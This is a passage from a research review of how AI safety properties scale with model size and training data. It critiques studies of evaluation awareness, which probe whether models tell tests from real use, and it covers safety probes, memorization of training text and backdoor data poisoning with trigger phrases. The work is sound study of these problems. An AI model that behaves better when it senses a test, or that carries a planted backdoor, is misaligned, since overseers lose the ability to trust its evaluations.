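A model almost thirteen times larger scored within about 5 points of the smaller one at every ratio, and slightly lower at the lowest ratio. Changing the ratio ninefold moved the score by more than 40 points in both models. On a fixed-data ladder, the attack would therefore work better on larger models, even though size makes little difference at a given ratio.

### Token count or tokens per parameter

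Anyone who prefers to think in tokens per parameter can rewrite the original equation. Since log D = log N + log(D/N),

y = constant + (a + b) log N + b log(D/N)

The coefficient on size has changed from a to a + b. In the example with slopes of +4 and −6, it has changed from +4 to −2, although the equation gives each model the same score as before. Replacing D with compute makes the coefficient a − b, or +10.

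Each of these coefficients gives the effect of size with the other variable in the equation held constant, so "the effect of size" has no definite value until the writer names that variable. From the same data, one paper could report that a behaviour grows with size after controlling for training tokens, and another could report that it shrinks with size after controlling for tokens per parameter.

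Which of the two variables is the right one? If the equation also contains N, the data can't decide. Both versions fit equally well and make identical predictions. Evidence can settle a narrower question, which is whether a single variable is enough. Each possibility corresponds to a relation between a and b, and predicts its own pattern across ladders:

| What the property depends on | Relation | Fixed-data trend | Fixed-ratio trend | Fixed-compute trend |
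|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters only | b = 0 | a | a | a |
| Tokens only | a = 0 | 0 | b | −b |
| Tokens per parameter only | a = −b | a | 0 | 2a |
| Compute only | a = b | a | 2a | 0 |

The answer differs from property to property, even in one set of experiments. Bergsma and colleagues trained hundreds of models at 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter to learn how to choose training settings. One setting controls how far back the final parameters average over updates. Its best value, as a fraction of the run, was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of tokens per parameter. The best batch size and the critical batch size depended on D alone.

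Earlier researchers had related the best batch size to compute. Bergsma and colleagues showed that this works only when either the ratio of tokens to parameters or the model size is fixed. In those cases compute rises with the number of training tokens, D, so a rule based on compute can work even when the best batch size depends on D rather than on compute.

Quantization after training falls between the simple cases. Kumar and colleagues call the damage an approximate power law in tokens per parameter, but in their fit it rises with data to the power 0.51 and falls with model size to the power 0.34. Because the data exponent is larger, damage grows with size on a fixed-ratio ladder.

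Benchmark studies often use compute alone, which assumes that a and b are equal. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) criticizes this assumption in earlier work and gives size and tokens separate terms. But accurate forecasts are weak evidence about the separate effects of size and data, because a law can predict well without getting the two slopes right. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) used results from checkpoints that took less compute to predict how often the largest Pythia model would solve mathematics problems. A law with separate terms for N and D fitted those checkpoints more closely than one based on compute, but it was not much better at predicting the largest model. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), a simple compute law with an adjustment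 for each model family slightly outperformed the paper's own method.

### The case for fixed-data families

In a fixed-data family, a lower ratio of tokens to parameters is part of what it means to train a larger model on the same text. An experimenter chooses N and D, which together determine the ratio D/N, so nobody can raise N while keeping both D and D/N constant. Keeping the ratio constant would require changing the amount of data too. Critics might say that users of such a family have failed to control for tokens per parameter, but the ratio is not a confounder in the usual sense of a separate factor that happens to vary along with size.

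On this view, *a* is a legitimate causal effect. It is how much the score would have changed if the developer had trained a model ten times larger on the same text. This holds even for the property that depends only on the ratio, because there too the larger model would score 5 points higher.

The reply is sound, but it doesn't support a forecast about future models if developers will train them on more text. That forecast has to use a + gb, where g depends on the developers' plans. Judging only by the fixed-data runs of Zhang and colleagues, one would expect a tenfold larger model to raise the critical batch size by 22%, but it would triple if the developer also used ten times the data.

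A fixed-data trend also does not show that a larger model behaves differently because of its greater capacity. The larger model is trained on far fewer tokens per parameter, and a smaller model might behave the same way if its training had stopped earlier. A study has to rule this out before attributing the difference to capacity. The quantity to hold constant therefore depends on the question.

The defence also applies only to families that hold the training data fixed. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a study of interventions on models' internal representations, bases its claims about size on comparisons within families, because comparisons across families mix the effects of size with those of training data, tokenizer and architecture. This is sensible, but training data can vary within a family too.

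*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) compares the smallest and largest members of six model families after heavy quantization, and describes this as "changing just the parameter size". It also says that the training data for each size cannot be observed from released models. But Google has published the token counts for Gemma 2, one of the six families, and the 9-billion-parameter model was trained on four times as many tokens as the 2-billion-parameter one. The study found that larger models generally withstood quantization better. If extra training data increases the damage from quantization, as Kumar and colleagues found, the benefit of size at a fixed number of training tokens may be greater than the Gemma 2 comparison suggests.

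### When the choice of ladder matters little

For the smallest and largest models in a family, with N₁ and N₂ parameters and D₁ and D₂ tokens, the simple equation gives the exact error from treating the observed trend as the size slope a:

error = |b| × |log(D₂/D₁)| / log(N₂/N₁)

Treating the trend as the fixed-ratio slope, a + b, gives an error of the same form, with the change in tokens per parameter in place of the change in D. If we know only an upper bound on b, substituting it into the formula gives an upper bound on the error.

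| Family | Error if read as the fixed-data slope | Error if read as the fixed-ratio slope |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | at most 0.01 × \|b\| | about 1 × \|b\| |
| Gemma 2 | 0.80 × \|b\| | 0.20 × \|b\| |
| Cerebras-GPT | about 1 × \|b\| | less than 0.01 × \|b\| |

With b = −6, the trend in Llama 3.1 would be within 0.06 points of the size slope. The trend in Gemma 2 would be 4.8 points from the size slope but only 1.2 from the fixed-ratio slope. When tokens per parameter barely vary, as in Cerebras-GPT, they can't explain the trend, but the trend still combines the effects of size and data. For a line fitted through several rungs, the fraction in the formula becomes the slope of a line fitted to log D against log N.

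The choice of ladder also matters little when b is close to zero. On any ladder between fixed compute and fixed ratio, g lies between −1 and 1, so the trend differs from a by at most |b|. For example, if a score rises by 4 points per tenfold rise in N and the data slope b is between −0.5 and 0.5, the size slope a is between 3.5 and 4.5.

If a score on a fixed-ratio ladder rises by only 1 point and b could be anywhere from −6 to +6, the size slope could be anywhere from −5 to +7. Runs at a single ratio determine only the combined effect of N and D, so evidence about b has to come from outside the ladder. Kricheli and colleagues therefore warn against using such runs to attribute separate shares of an improvement to size and data.

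### Curves, interactions and thresholds

This arithmetic assumes that a and b are constant, but for pretraining loss they vary. In the formula fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues, with D held at 300 billion tokens, loss falls at a rate of 0.28 per tenfold increase in N around 1 billion parameters, but only 0.04 around 280 billion. Two fixed-data ladders could therefore give very different size slopes just because they cover different ranges of N.

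A curve can also change direction within a single ladder. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted pass rates with a formula of the same shape and calculated the penalty for departing from the best split between N and D, which grows slowly near the optimum and faster further away, on both sides. With the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to loss, a model half or twice the ideal size for its compute has about 2% more avoidable loss, and one a tenth or ten times that size has 25 to 28% more. Performance on a fixed-compute ladder can therefore improve and then decline as models get larger, and a straight line through the whole ladder might look flat.

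When size and data interact, the effect of size depends on the amount of data. Maia Polo and colleagues add a term for this, c log N log D, which makes the size slope a + c log D. Suppose the size slope is 4 points at 100 billion tokens and increases by 1 for each tenfold increase in data. A family trained on 300 billion tokens would then have a slope of 4.5, and one trained on 15 trillion would have a slope of 6.2. Both families are fixed-data ladders, so a report of the slope has to give the value of D as well as state that it was fixed.

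Maia Polo and colleagues found some evidence of such interactions in benchmark results from 30 model families. The relative importance of model size and training data also varied by skill. Their "reasoning" factor, drawn mainly from mathematics, science and logic tests, depended mostly on model size, while their "knowledge" factor depended strongly on both size and the number of training tokens.

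The equation fails more abruptly when there is a threshold. Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can reduce its loss on them only by memorizing. The models stored more as the dataset grew, until they reached their capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Given a dataset of 3.6 million bits, a model with 100,000 parameters would therefore memorize about a tenth of the data. A model with 1 million parameters could just hold all of it, and one with 10 million would have capacity left over. On this fixed-data ladder, the share memorized rises from 10% to 100% and then stays there, so the size slope is 90 percentage points over the first step and zero over the second. On a fixed-ratio ladder, data and capacity grow together, so the share is the same at every size and the results don't show the threshold.

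## Checking a published claim that a behaviour grows with model size

Evaluation awareness is a language model's internal ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It worries safety researchers because a model that recognizes a test could behave better during it than elsewhere. Two studies measured how this ability changes with model size, using the same data and nearly the same method, but reached different conclusions about whether it grows.

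### A power law across four families

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation awareness rises with model size as a power law. The study tested instruction-tuned models from four families, with 270 million to 70 billion parameters. The paper gives a total of 15 models but names only ten in those families: five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Llama 3.1 and Microsoft's Phi-3, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

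They used a linear probe, which uses a direction in a model's internal activations to separate two kinds of text. To find the direction, they ran each model on 203 synthetic questions with two contrasting answers, one that fits a test and one that fits ordinary use. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for one kind of answer from the average for the other. They then used the direction to score 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half from tests and half from ordinary use.

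The result is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For each model, Chaudhary and colleagues kept the best layer and plotted how far its AUROC was from 0.5, in either direction.

The paper draws one smoothed curve through the models from all four families. It gives no exponent for the power law and no table of scores, so readers can't use the law to make the forecasts the paper promises. A rising power law would also eventually fail, because an AUROC can't differ from 0.5 by more than 0.5.

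Chaudhary and colleagues also tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 but left it out of the main analysis, citing evidence that Qwen models had seen some benchmarks during training. They also describe the family's results as anomalous, and their appendix shows that its scores do not rise with size. Leaving out a family partly because it doesn't follow the trend makes the trend look more general than it is.

### Eleven models from three families

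In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the measurement with more sizes per family, including six from Qwen2.5, and also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test. Depths below are on a scale from 0 (the first layer) to 1 (the last).

| Model | AUROC at the best layer | Depth of the best layer | Accuracy when asked |
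|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 52% |

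The Qwen2.5 scores go up, down and partly up again, and a straight line fitted to them is almost flat. The Gemma 2 scores fall at every step. With 200 prompts of each kind, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.7 is about 0.026, so the gap between Qwen2.5 14B and 32B could easily be noise. Gemma 2's total drop of 0.17 is much too large to be noise.

The behaviour still doesn't rise with size when all eleven models are pooled. A straight line fitted to them falls by about 0.07 per tenfold increase in size, though the uncertainty is nearly as large as the slope.

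Gemma 2's accuracy when asked also falls from 77% to 51%, so the probe is probably not the only reason for that family's trend. In Qwen2.5, the 1.5B and 3B models have the highest AUROCs but do slightly worse than guessing when asked.

Manek also checked whether the models had memorized the test prompts. Given the first 60% of a question, none of the models came close to reproducing the rest. The prompts were also harder for every model to predict than similar ones from the same dataset. This weakens the case for excluding Qwen2.5, although the models' training data may still have included text about AI testing in general.

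### Where the two sets of models sit on the chart

The table below covers seven of the ten models that Chaudhary and colleagues name, and five of Manek's eleven.

| Family | Used by | Training tokens, smallest model to largest | Tokens per parameter, smallest model to largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Chaudhary and colleagues | 6, 2, 4, 12 and 14 trillion | 22,000, 2,000, 1,000, 1,000 and 520 |
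| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | Chaudhary and colleagues | over 15 trillion for both | 1,900 and 210 |
| Gemma 2 | Manek | 2, 8 and 13 trillion | 760, 870 and 480 |
| Llama 3.2 | Manek | up to 9 trillion for both | up to 7,300 and 2,800 |

Across the seven models behind the reported power law, tokens per parameter fall about a hundredfold as model size rises. The curve could therefore be evidence that awareness grows with size, or that it falls as tokens per parameter rise.

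The ratio explains less of Manek's results. From Gemma 2 2B to 9B, tokens per parameter barely change but the AUROC falls by 0.10, so most of that drop must come from something else, such as size, the fourfold increase in training tokens, or both. Manek gives no token counts for Qwen2.5. If Alibaba trained all six sizes on the same amount of text, the ratio would fall steadily by a factor of 64 from the smallest model to the largest. That could produce the up-and-down pattern in the results only if the effect of the ratio changed direction.

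Neither study tests the effect of tokens per parameter, because neither includes models of the same size trained on different amounts of text.

### Other explanations

The most obvious weakness of the pooled curve is that three of its four families contribute only one or two models. Gemma 3 contributes more, but its 27-billion-parameter model was an outlier in the layer-by-layer results. The curve therefore depends heavily on comparing small Gemma models with a large Llama model, and these models also differ in architecture, training text and post-training.

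Google distilled the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models but not the 27B, which could affect the trend. This difference in training might contribute to the drop of 0.07 from 9B to 27B, but the larger drop is from 2B to 9B, and both of those models were distilled.

The probes may also be detecting the format of a prompt. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat. The probe classified 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests when they were rewritten in benchmark format, and none of the conversational test items as tests. When Devbunova trained a probe on both formats for each context, the error on rewritten requests fell to 7.2%, so the model may hold some real information about context. Because the experiment used only one model, it can't show whether sensitivity to format changes with size.

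Some of Manek's best layers are suspiciously early. For Qwen2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, the best depth is 0.021, which is the first layer. Manek reads the activations that enter each layer, so if the numbering is as described, these are the stored vectors for individual tokens, before the model has combined any of them. Manek builds the probe direction from the answer token, such as A or B, so the direction would contain only the difference between the vectors for those letters, which has nothing to do with testing. The AUROC of 0.754 would then reflect which words appear in the two sets of prompts. Manek suggests instead that larger models represent the context earlier and more abstractly.

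Both papers also choose the best layer using the same 400 prompts on which they report results. This favours models with more layers, because the highest score is picked from a larger set. It could contribute to a rising trend, but not to Gemma 2's decline, since the number of layers in that family increases with model size, from 26 to 46.

### When a pooled trend agrees with a family

A pooled trend isn't always misleading. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models plan tasks for robots. They fitted one line through 18 open models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. The share of workable plans rose by 26.8 percentage points per tenfold increase in size, but the share that avoided danger, whether or not the plan worked, rose by only 4.5 points.

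Their figures for Llama allow a rough check. From Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.1 405B, the two shares rise by about 25 and 5 percentage points per tenfold increase in size, close to the pooled slopes. So differences between developers probably didn't cause the contrast, though this check uses only two models, and Meta made the smaller one by pruning a larger model.

In the same study, turning on step-by-step reasoning in one DeepSeek model raised its share of workable plans by 47.8 points with no change in the model's size. That is more than the line predicts for a tenfold increase in parameters.

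### Safety probes with cleaner trends

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) found much more regular trends on other tasks. They trained probes on 20 base models from five families to detect six things, including false statements, sycophancy and jailbreaks. Each dataset consists of paired texts that differ only in the words that decide the label, so the probes can't use format to predict the label. Error, measured as 1 minus AUROC, fell with model size in all 30 combinations of task and family.

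The slopes differ, however. These are the results for detecting false statements with up to a million labelled examples:

| Family | Number of sizes | Largest size relative to smallest | Error multiplied by, per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 12 times | 0.76 |
| Gemma 4 | 4 | 6.1 times | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 147 times | 0.86 |
| OLMo 3 | 2 | 4.4 times | 0.89 |
| Ministral 3 | 3 | 3.6 times | 0.93 |

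Over a tenfold increase in size, this means a 61% reduction in error for Qwen3.5 but only 21% for Ministral 3.

Part of the spread may come from the narrow range of sizes in some families. Wu and Wei refitted the law to groups of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models. With two sizes, the factor per doubling ranged from 0.67 to 1.06, where a factor above 1 means error rises with size. With four sizes, it stayed between 0.84 and 0.89. The slopes of OLMo 3 and Ministral 3 fall within those found for Qwen2.5 over similarly narrow size ranges, but the slopes of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 are steeper.

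The way Mistral made Ministral 3 could also flatten its slope. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), the company pruned a 24-billion-parameter model to 14 billion parameters, then to 8 billion, then to 3 billion, with distillation from the original model at each stage. The smallest model therefore inherits some of what a much larger one learned. Ministral 3 also gains less with size than Gemma 3 on a corrected version of MMLU, improving by 8.5 points from 3B to 14B, while Gemma 3 improves by 14 points from 4B to 12B.

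For Gemma 4, the slope depends on how one counts parameters. Wu and Wei include all embeddings, which gives the smallest model about 5 billion parameters. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* also lists an effective count of 2.3 billion for that model. Using effective counts for it and the next size up would make the factor roughly 0.85 instead of 0.79, which would put Gemma 4 next to Qwen2.5.

Wu and Wei's formulas don't include pretraining tokens (the D in the paper is the number of labels used to train the probe). But an appendix tracks the error of a simpler probe, which reads only the last token, during OLMo 3's pretraining. In the 7-billion-parameter model, error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first training stage. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.177 after 15,000 steps to 0.103.

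In both models, error falls by roughly a quarter for each tenfold increase in training steps. On this probe, each doubling of size in OLMo 3 multiplies error by 0.82. Doubling the training text as well would bring the factor to about 0.75, if the trend within each run reflects the amount of text and not the falling learning rate. The factor for a doubling of size ranges from 0.72 to 0.96 across the five families, so different token budgets could explain a noticeable part of the spread. Wu and Wei suggest a joint law for size and training length as future work.

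A later training stage, with only about 3% as many steps, then cut the 7-billion-parameter model's error by another 30%. A joint law would therefore need to account for the content of the training data as well as the amount.

Wu and Wei's results also suggest a problem with the evaluation-awareness probes. They found that training a good probe takes far fewer labels in larger models. Reaching half of the possible improvement took 8,200 labels in Qwen2.5 0.5B but 240 in the 72B model. The evaluation-awareness studies built each probe from 203 pairs, or about 400 examples. With so few, a larger model might score higher because its probe is easier to learn, even if the smaller model contains the same information.

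### Models that "differ only in size"

Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on 121 models. They describe their comparisons within the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, Gemma 3, and Llama 3 families as controlled, because the models in each family share an architecture and post-training and "differ only in size".

The Gemma 3 models differ in more than size. They were trained on between 2 and 14 trillion tokens, and the 1-billion-parameter model lacks the larger models' image encoder. The Llama 3 models would also differ in more than size if the comparison includes Llama 3.2 3B, a pruned model that appears elsewhere in the paper.

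The mistake matters because Deniz and colleagues use the scores to suggest that models need a minimum size to learn complex safety behaviours, and that adding parameters beyond that size helps little. Average scores rise quickly up to about 4 billion parameters and slowly after that. Qwen3.5, for example, gains 14 points from 0.8B to 4B but only 3 more by 27B.

In Gemma 3, the number of training tokens triples between the 4 and 12 billion parameter models. If more training text makes some scores worse, greater size could still be improving them despite the plateau. That is plausible for the privacy tests, one of which checks whether a model reproduces e-mail addresses it may have seen in training. Some of the plateau may also be a ceiling effect, since Qwen3.5 9B already scores 98.8 out of 100 on resistance to jailbreaks. Deniz and colleagues have better evidence for their other conclusion,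 that post-training matters more than size above this point, because they also compare models of the same size with different post-training.

### A reviewer's checklist

1. Does the paper list parameters and training tokens for every model? None of these five does. A reviewer can ask for a table with both, and for a note on how the authors counted embeddings and inactive experts.

2. Does the trend appear within families? Wu and Wei's test suggests looking for at least four sizes over a tenfold range. Their own Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 results meet that standard. So do Manek's for Qwen2.5, where the trend is absent. Gemma 3 would meet it for Chaudhary and colleagues, but they don't report a separate fit.

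3. Did the authors leave out any models because of their results? Chaudhary and colleagues did so with Qwen2.5, at least in part. The main text should show the trend with and without the excluded family.

4. Did the developer make every size in the same way? Distillation is a concern for Manek's Gemma 2 results, and pruning for the Llama 3.2 and Ministral 3 models.

5. Would a different measurement give the same trend? Manek's direct questions support the decline in Gemma 2 but not the pattern in Qwen2.5. For probes, a reviewer should ask for a layer chosen on separate data and a test with the format held constant.

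6. Is there any evidence about training data at a fixed size? Only Wu and Wei provide some, from the OLMo 3 checkpoints. Without such evidence, the data slope *b* could be large enough to change the sign of the size slope.

7. Does the conclusion go beyond what varied? Chaudhary and colleagues call model capacity a key driver of evaluation awareness and say their law can forecast deceptive behaviour. Their experiment measured how well a probe separates two sets of prompts, in models that differ in much more than capacity. Zhang, Qu and colleagues are on firmer ground when they say that planning improved faster than danger avoidance across the models they tested.

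## Memorization and data poisoning, measured with size and data varied separately

Researchers have trained models of the same size on different amounts of text to study two safety properties, memorization and vulnerability to data poisoning. Neither study of evaluation awareness did this. Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce or recognize particular passages from its training data, which can expose private or copyrighted text. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in the training data to teach the model a harmful behaviour. More training text clearly reduces memorization of a given passage but has had little visible effect on vulnerability to poisoning.

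### The older finding that larger models memorize more

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested four GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They gave each model the start of a passage from its training data and checked whether its most likely continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly. The share of passages extracted this way rose by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, a trend that fit all four models almost exactly.

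To check that the larger models weren't just better at guessing, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

The 19-point figure comes from a sample that deliberately over-represents passages repeated many times in the training data. In a random sample of long passages, the largest model completed 7% and the smallest 4%, a difference of only about 2 points per tenfold increase in size.

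All the GPT-Neo models were trained on the Pile, so comparing them varies size while holding data roughly fixed, assuming that each model processed about the same number of tokens. The 19 points are then close to the effect of size alone. Carlini and colleagues concluded that memorization would probably get worse as models grew, unless developers took steps against it. But developers usually train larger new models on more text as well, and this experiment couldn't show the effect of the extra text.

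Differences between families already suggested that the training data mattered a great deal. Even the 66-billion-parameter model in Meta's OPT family reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model. OPT's training data overlapped with the Pile, but its developers had added other sources and removed duplicates. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that memorization rises almost linearly with the logarithm of size in Pythia, OLMo and OpenLLaMA, but that the rate varies significantly between families.

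### How many bits a parameter can store

Morris and colleagues estimated from an experiment with random strings that a model can memorize 3.6 bits per parameter, which may explain why both size and data matter. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 704 bits. If a trained model can encode the strings in fewer bits than that, the saving is the amount it has memorized, and the largest total saving across dataset sizes is the model's capacity.

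Training in 32-bit precision instead of 16-bit raised capacity only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) also found that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, in both one-layer and twelve-layer models. Larger models in that study memorized a sequence of a given frequency earlier in training, so they seem to need fewer repeats as well as having more capacity.

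Membership inference works only if a model's loss is noticeably lower on training text than on similar unseen text. That gap comes from what the model has stored about each training passage. Once the model reaches its storage capacity, it stores less about each passage as more are added.

For example, a model with 1.56 billion parameters can store about 5.6 billion bits. The table below lists Morris and colleagues' results at this size and adds the capacity per passage, assuming 64 tokens per passage, as in their other experiments on text.

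| Passages in the dataset | Tokens per parameter | Capacity per passage | Membership inference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.9 million | 0.8 | 297 bits | 95.9 |
| 76.8 million | 3.2 | 73 bits | 71.1 |
| 170.7 million | 7.0 | 33 bits | 54.6 |

A model with a loss of 2 nats per token needs about 185 bits to encode 64 tokens of unseen text. The model therefore has room to store every passage of the smallest dataset completely, but less than a fifth of each passage of the largest, where the attack does little better than the 50 expected from guessing.

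The average capacity per token is 3.6 bits divided by the number of distinct tokens per parameter. For a 64-token passage, this gives about 9 bits in Pythia 12B, 0.05 bits in Pythia 70M and 0.12 bits in Llama 3.1 8B. Morris and colleagues predict that the attack fails on the average passage when a model has 100 or more tokens per parameter, as most current models do.

Individual passages can differ greatly from these averages. Text that appears hundreds of times in a corpus can take up far more than its share of a model's capacity, and the sample used by Carlini and colleagues contained a lot of it. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates carefully. On their large datasets, they could extract training passages no more often than unseen ones, so the model could have guessed the extractable text without having seen it. To predict the risk for a particular passage, a researcher also has to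 know how often it was repeated.

### Hubble: two sizes, two corpora and a known number of repeats

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) varied size, data and repetition separately. Their main experiment used models with 1.2 and 8.3 billion parameters, which they call 1B and 8B. At each size, they trained separate models on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens.

| | 100 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
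|---|---|---|
| 1B | 83 tokens per parameter | 417 tokens per parameter |
| 8B | 12 tokens per parameter | 60 tokens per parameter |

Each cell of this table represents two models, for a total of eight. The standard model was trained on ordinary web text. The perturbed model was trained on almost the same text in the same order, with added passages that included extracts from books and Wikipedia, biographies, court records, chat logs and benchmark questions.

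Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, although some of the smaller datasets used fewer levels. In ordinary training data, a frequently repeated sentence may also be unusually simple, so it is hard to tell whether repetition or simplicity made a model memorize it. Random assignment removes this problem, and the texts that appear 0 times serve as a comparison group. Wei and colleagues also removed 7,540 training documents that overlapped with the inserted texts, since these would have made the counts wrong.

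The inserted text came to about 80 million tokens in each corpus, or 0.08% of the smaller one and 0.016% of the larger. The smaller corpus was the first 100 billion tokens of the larger, so the two had the same sources.

When both models were trained on 500 billion tokens, the 8B model memorized more than the 1B model on every task at the same number of repeats, and its memorization became measurable after fewer repeats. The 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less on nearly every task than the 8B model trained on fewer tokens. Wei and colleagues call this effect dilution and conclude that the risk of memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus.

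Their membership inference results show the size effect in detail. The scores are AUROCs for a loss-based attack on the two perturbed models trained on 500 billion tokens. The book passages come from little-read books.

| Times inserted | Books, 1B | Books, 8B | Biographies, 1B | Biographies, 8B | MMLU, 1B | MMLU, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.538 | 0.499 | 0.529 |
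| 4 | 0.504 | 0.556 | 0.557 | 0.652 | 0.524 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.552 | 0.732 | 0.696 | 0.897 | 0.575 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.730 | 0.996 | 0.928 | 1.000 | 0.748 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The standard 8B model, which never saw the inserted texts, scored between 0.459 and 0.545 on the same tests. All six scores for a single insertion fall within that range, so they are not evidence of memorization.

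For book passages, the 8B model scores almost exactly the same at 4, 16 and 64 repeats as the 1B model does at 16, 64 and 256, so it needs about a quarter as many repeats. Interpolating between the rows gives about a third as many for biographies and about a seventh for MMLU questions.

The effect of model size is large at 16 repeats but disappears by 256, where both models score at or near 1. Someone who tested only texts repeated 256 times would conclude that model size doesn't affect memorization.

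The choice of measurement also affects how many repeats are needed to detect memorization. The 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens showed significant memorization, as measured by loss, of Wikipedia passages inserted four times. A test of whether the model could continue the passages word for word detected no memorization until they were inserted 16 times.

One of the inserted benchmarks, ELLie, was useless for measuring dilution because many of its examples share a first sentence, and random assignment had put related examples at different repeat levels. The perturbed models scored above 50% even on examples supposedly absent from their training data, while the standard models scored close to zero. Similar experiments should therefore assign related examples as a group.

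### Following a nearly fixed ratio

Two of the Hubble cells have similar ratios of tokens to parameters, 83 for the 1B model trained on 100 billion tokens and 60 for the 8B model trained on 500 billion. The larger model has 6.9 times as many parameters and 5 times as much data, a steepness of 0.83, which is fairly close to a fixed-ratio ladder. It should memorize more because of its size but less because of dilution by the additional data.

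Wei and colleagues give membership inference scores only for models trained on 500 billion tokens, so the 1B model's score at 100 billion has to be estimated. If only the relative frequency of insertions matters at a given model size, 16 insertions in 100 billion tokens are equivalent to 80 in 500 billion. The estimates in the first column come from interpolating between the 1B model's reported scores to get a value for 80 insertions.

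| Texts inserted 16 times | 1B, 100 billion tokens (estimated) | 8B, 500 billion tokens (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Biographies | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| MMLU | 0.79 | 0.86 |

Along this nearly fixed-ratio step, memorization fell slightly for two kinds of text and rose slightly for the third. At equal data, the same increase in size raised the scores by 0.18 to 0.28. A study that compared models only at a fixed ratio could therefore report that size hardly matters, because the large, opposing effects of size and data would nearly cancel.

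The estimate depends on how strong dilution is. If using five times as much data had only the same effect as halving the number of repeats, the 1B model at 100 billion tokens would score about 0.64, 0.81 and 0.66, and memorization would rise along the step for all three kinds of text. The two separate effects are clear, but whether memorization rises or falls with model size at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters remains uncertain.

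### What two sizes and two corpora cannot show

With two values of N and two of D, a researcher can estimate a size slope, a data slope and an interaction between them, but four cells are too few to also test whether the trends are linear. Dilution could weaken beyond 500 billion tokens, or the effect of size could level off between 1B and 8B, and these results would not show it.

Each cell also contains only one perturbed model. Scores on the many inserted texts give precise estimates for that model, but they don't show how much the result would change if Wei and colleagues retrained it with a different random seed.

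The two sizes also differ in depth, with 16 layers in the 1B model and 36 in the 8B. Wei and colleagues trained further 1B models with 8 and 32 layers, changing the width to keep the number of parameters about the same. The deeper models memorized slightly more, so part of the difference between 1B and 8B may come from depth. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) also found that adding layers increased memorization in much smaller models, and that adding training data reduced it, but there the deeper models also had more parameters.

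The effect of dilution also depends on when a text appears. In a separate set of 1B models, Wei and colleagues inserted all the repeats during one part of training. By the end, the models had forgotten texts inserted in the first quarter, but they had memorized texts inserted in the last quarter better than a model trained with the repeats spread throughout. A developer who adds 400 billion tokens of web text and then finishes training on a small collection containing private data may get much less protection than the main experiment suggests.

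The experiment covers ratios from 12 to 417 tokens per parameter. Many current small models are trained on thousands of tokens per parameter, so applying the results to them means extrapolating.

### Poisoning with a fixed number of documents

In earlier pretraining experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, so attacking a model trained on twenty times more text would take twenty times as many poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough.

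The researchers studied a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. The trigger made the model produce gibberish, a harmless stand-in that can be measured without first turning the model into an assistant. They trained models of four sizes from scratch at about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes at half and double that ratio.

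| Parameters | Half the data | About 20 tokens per parameter | Double the data |
|---|---|---|---|
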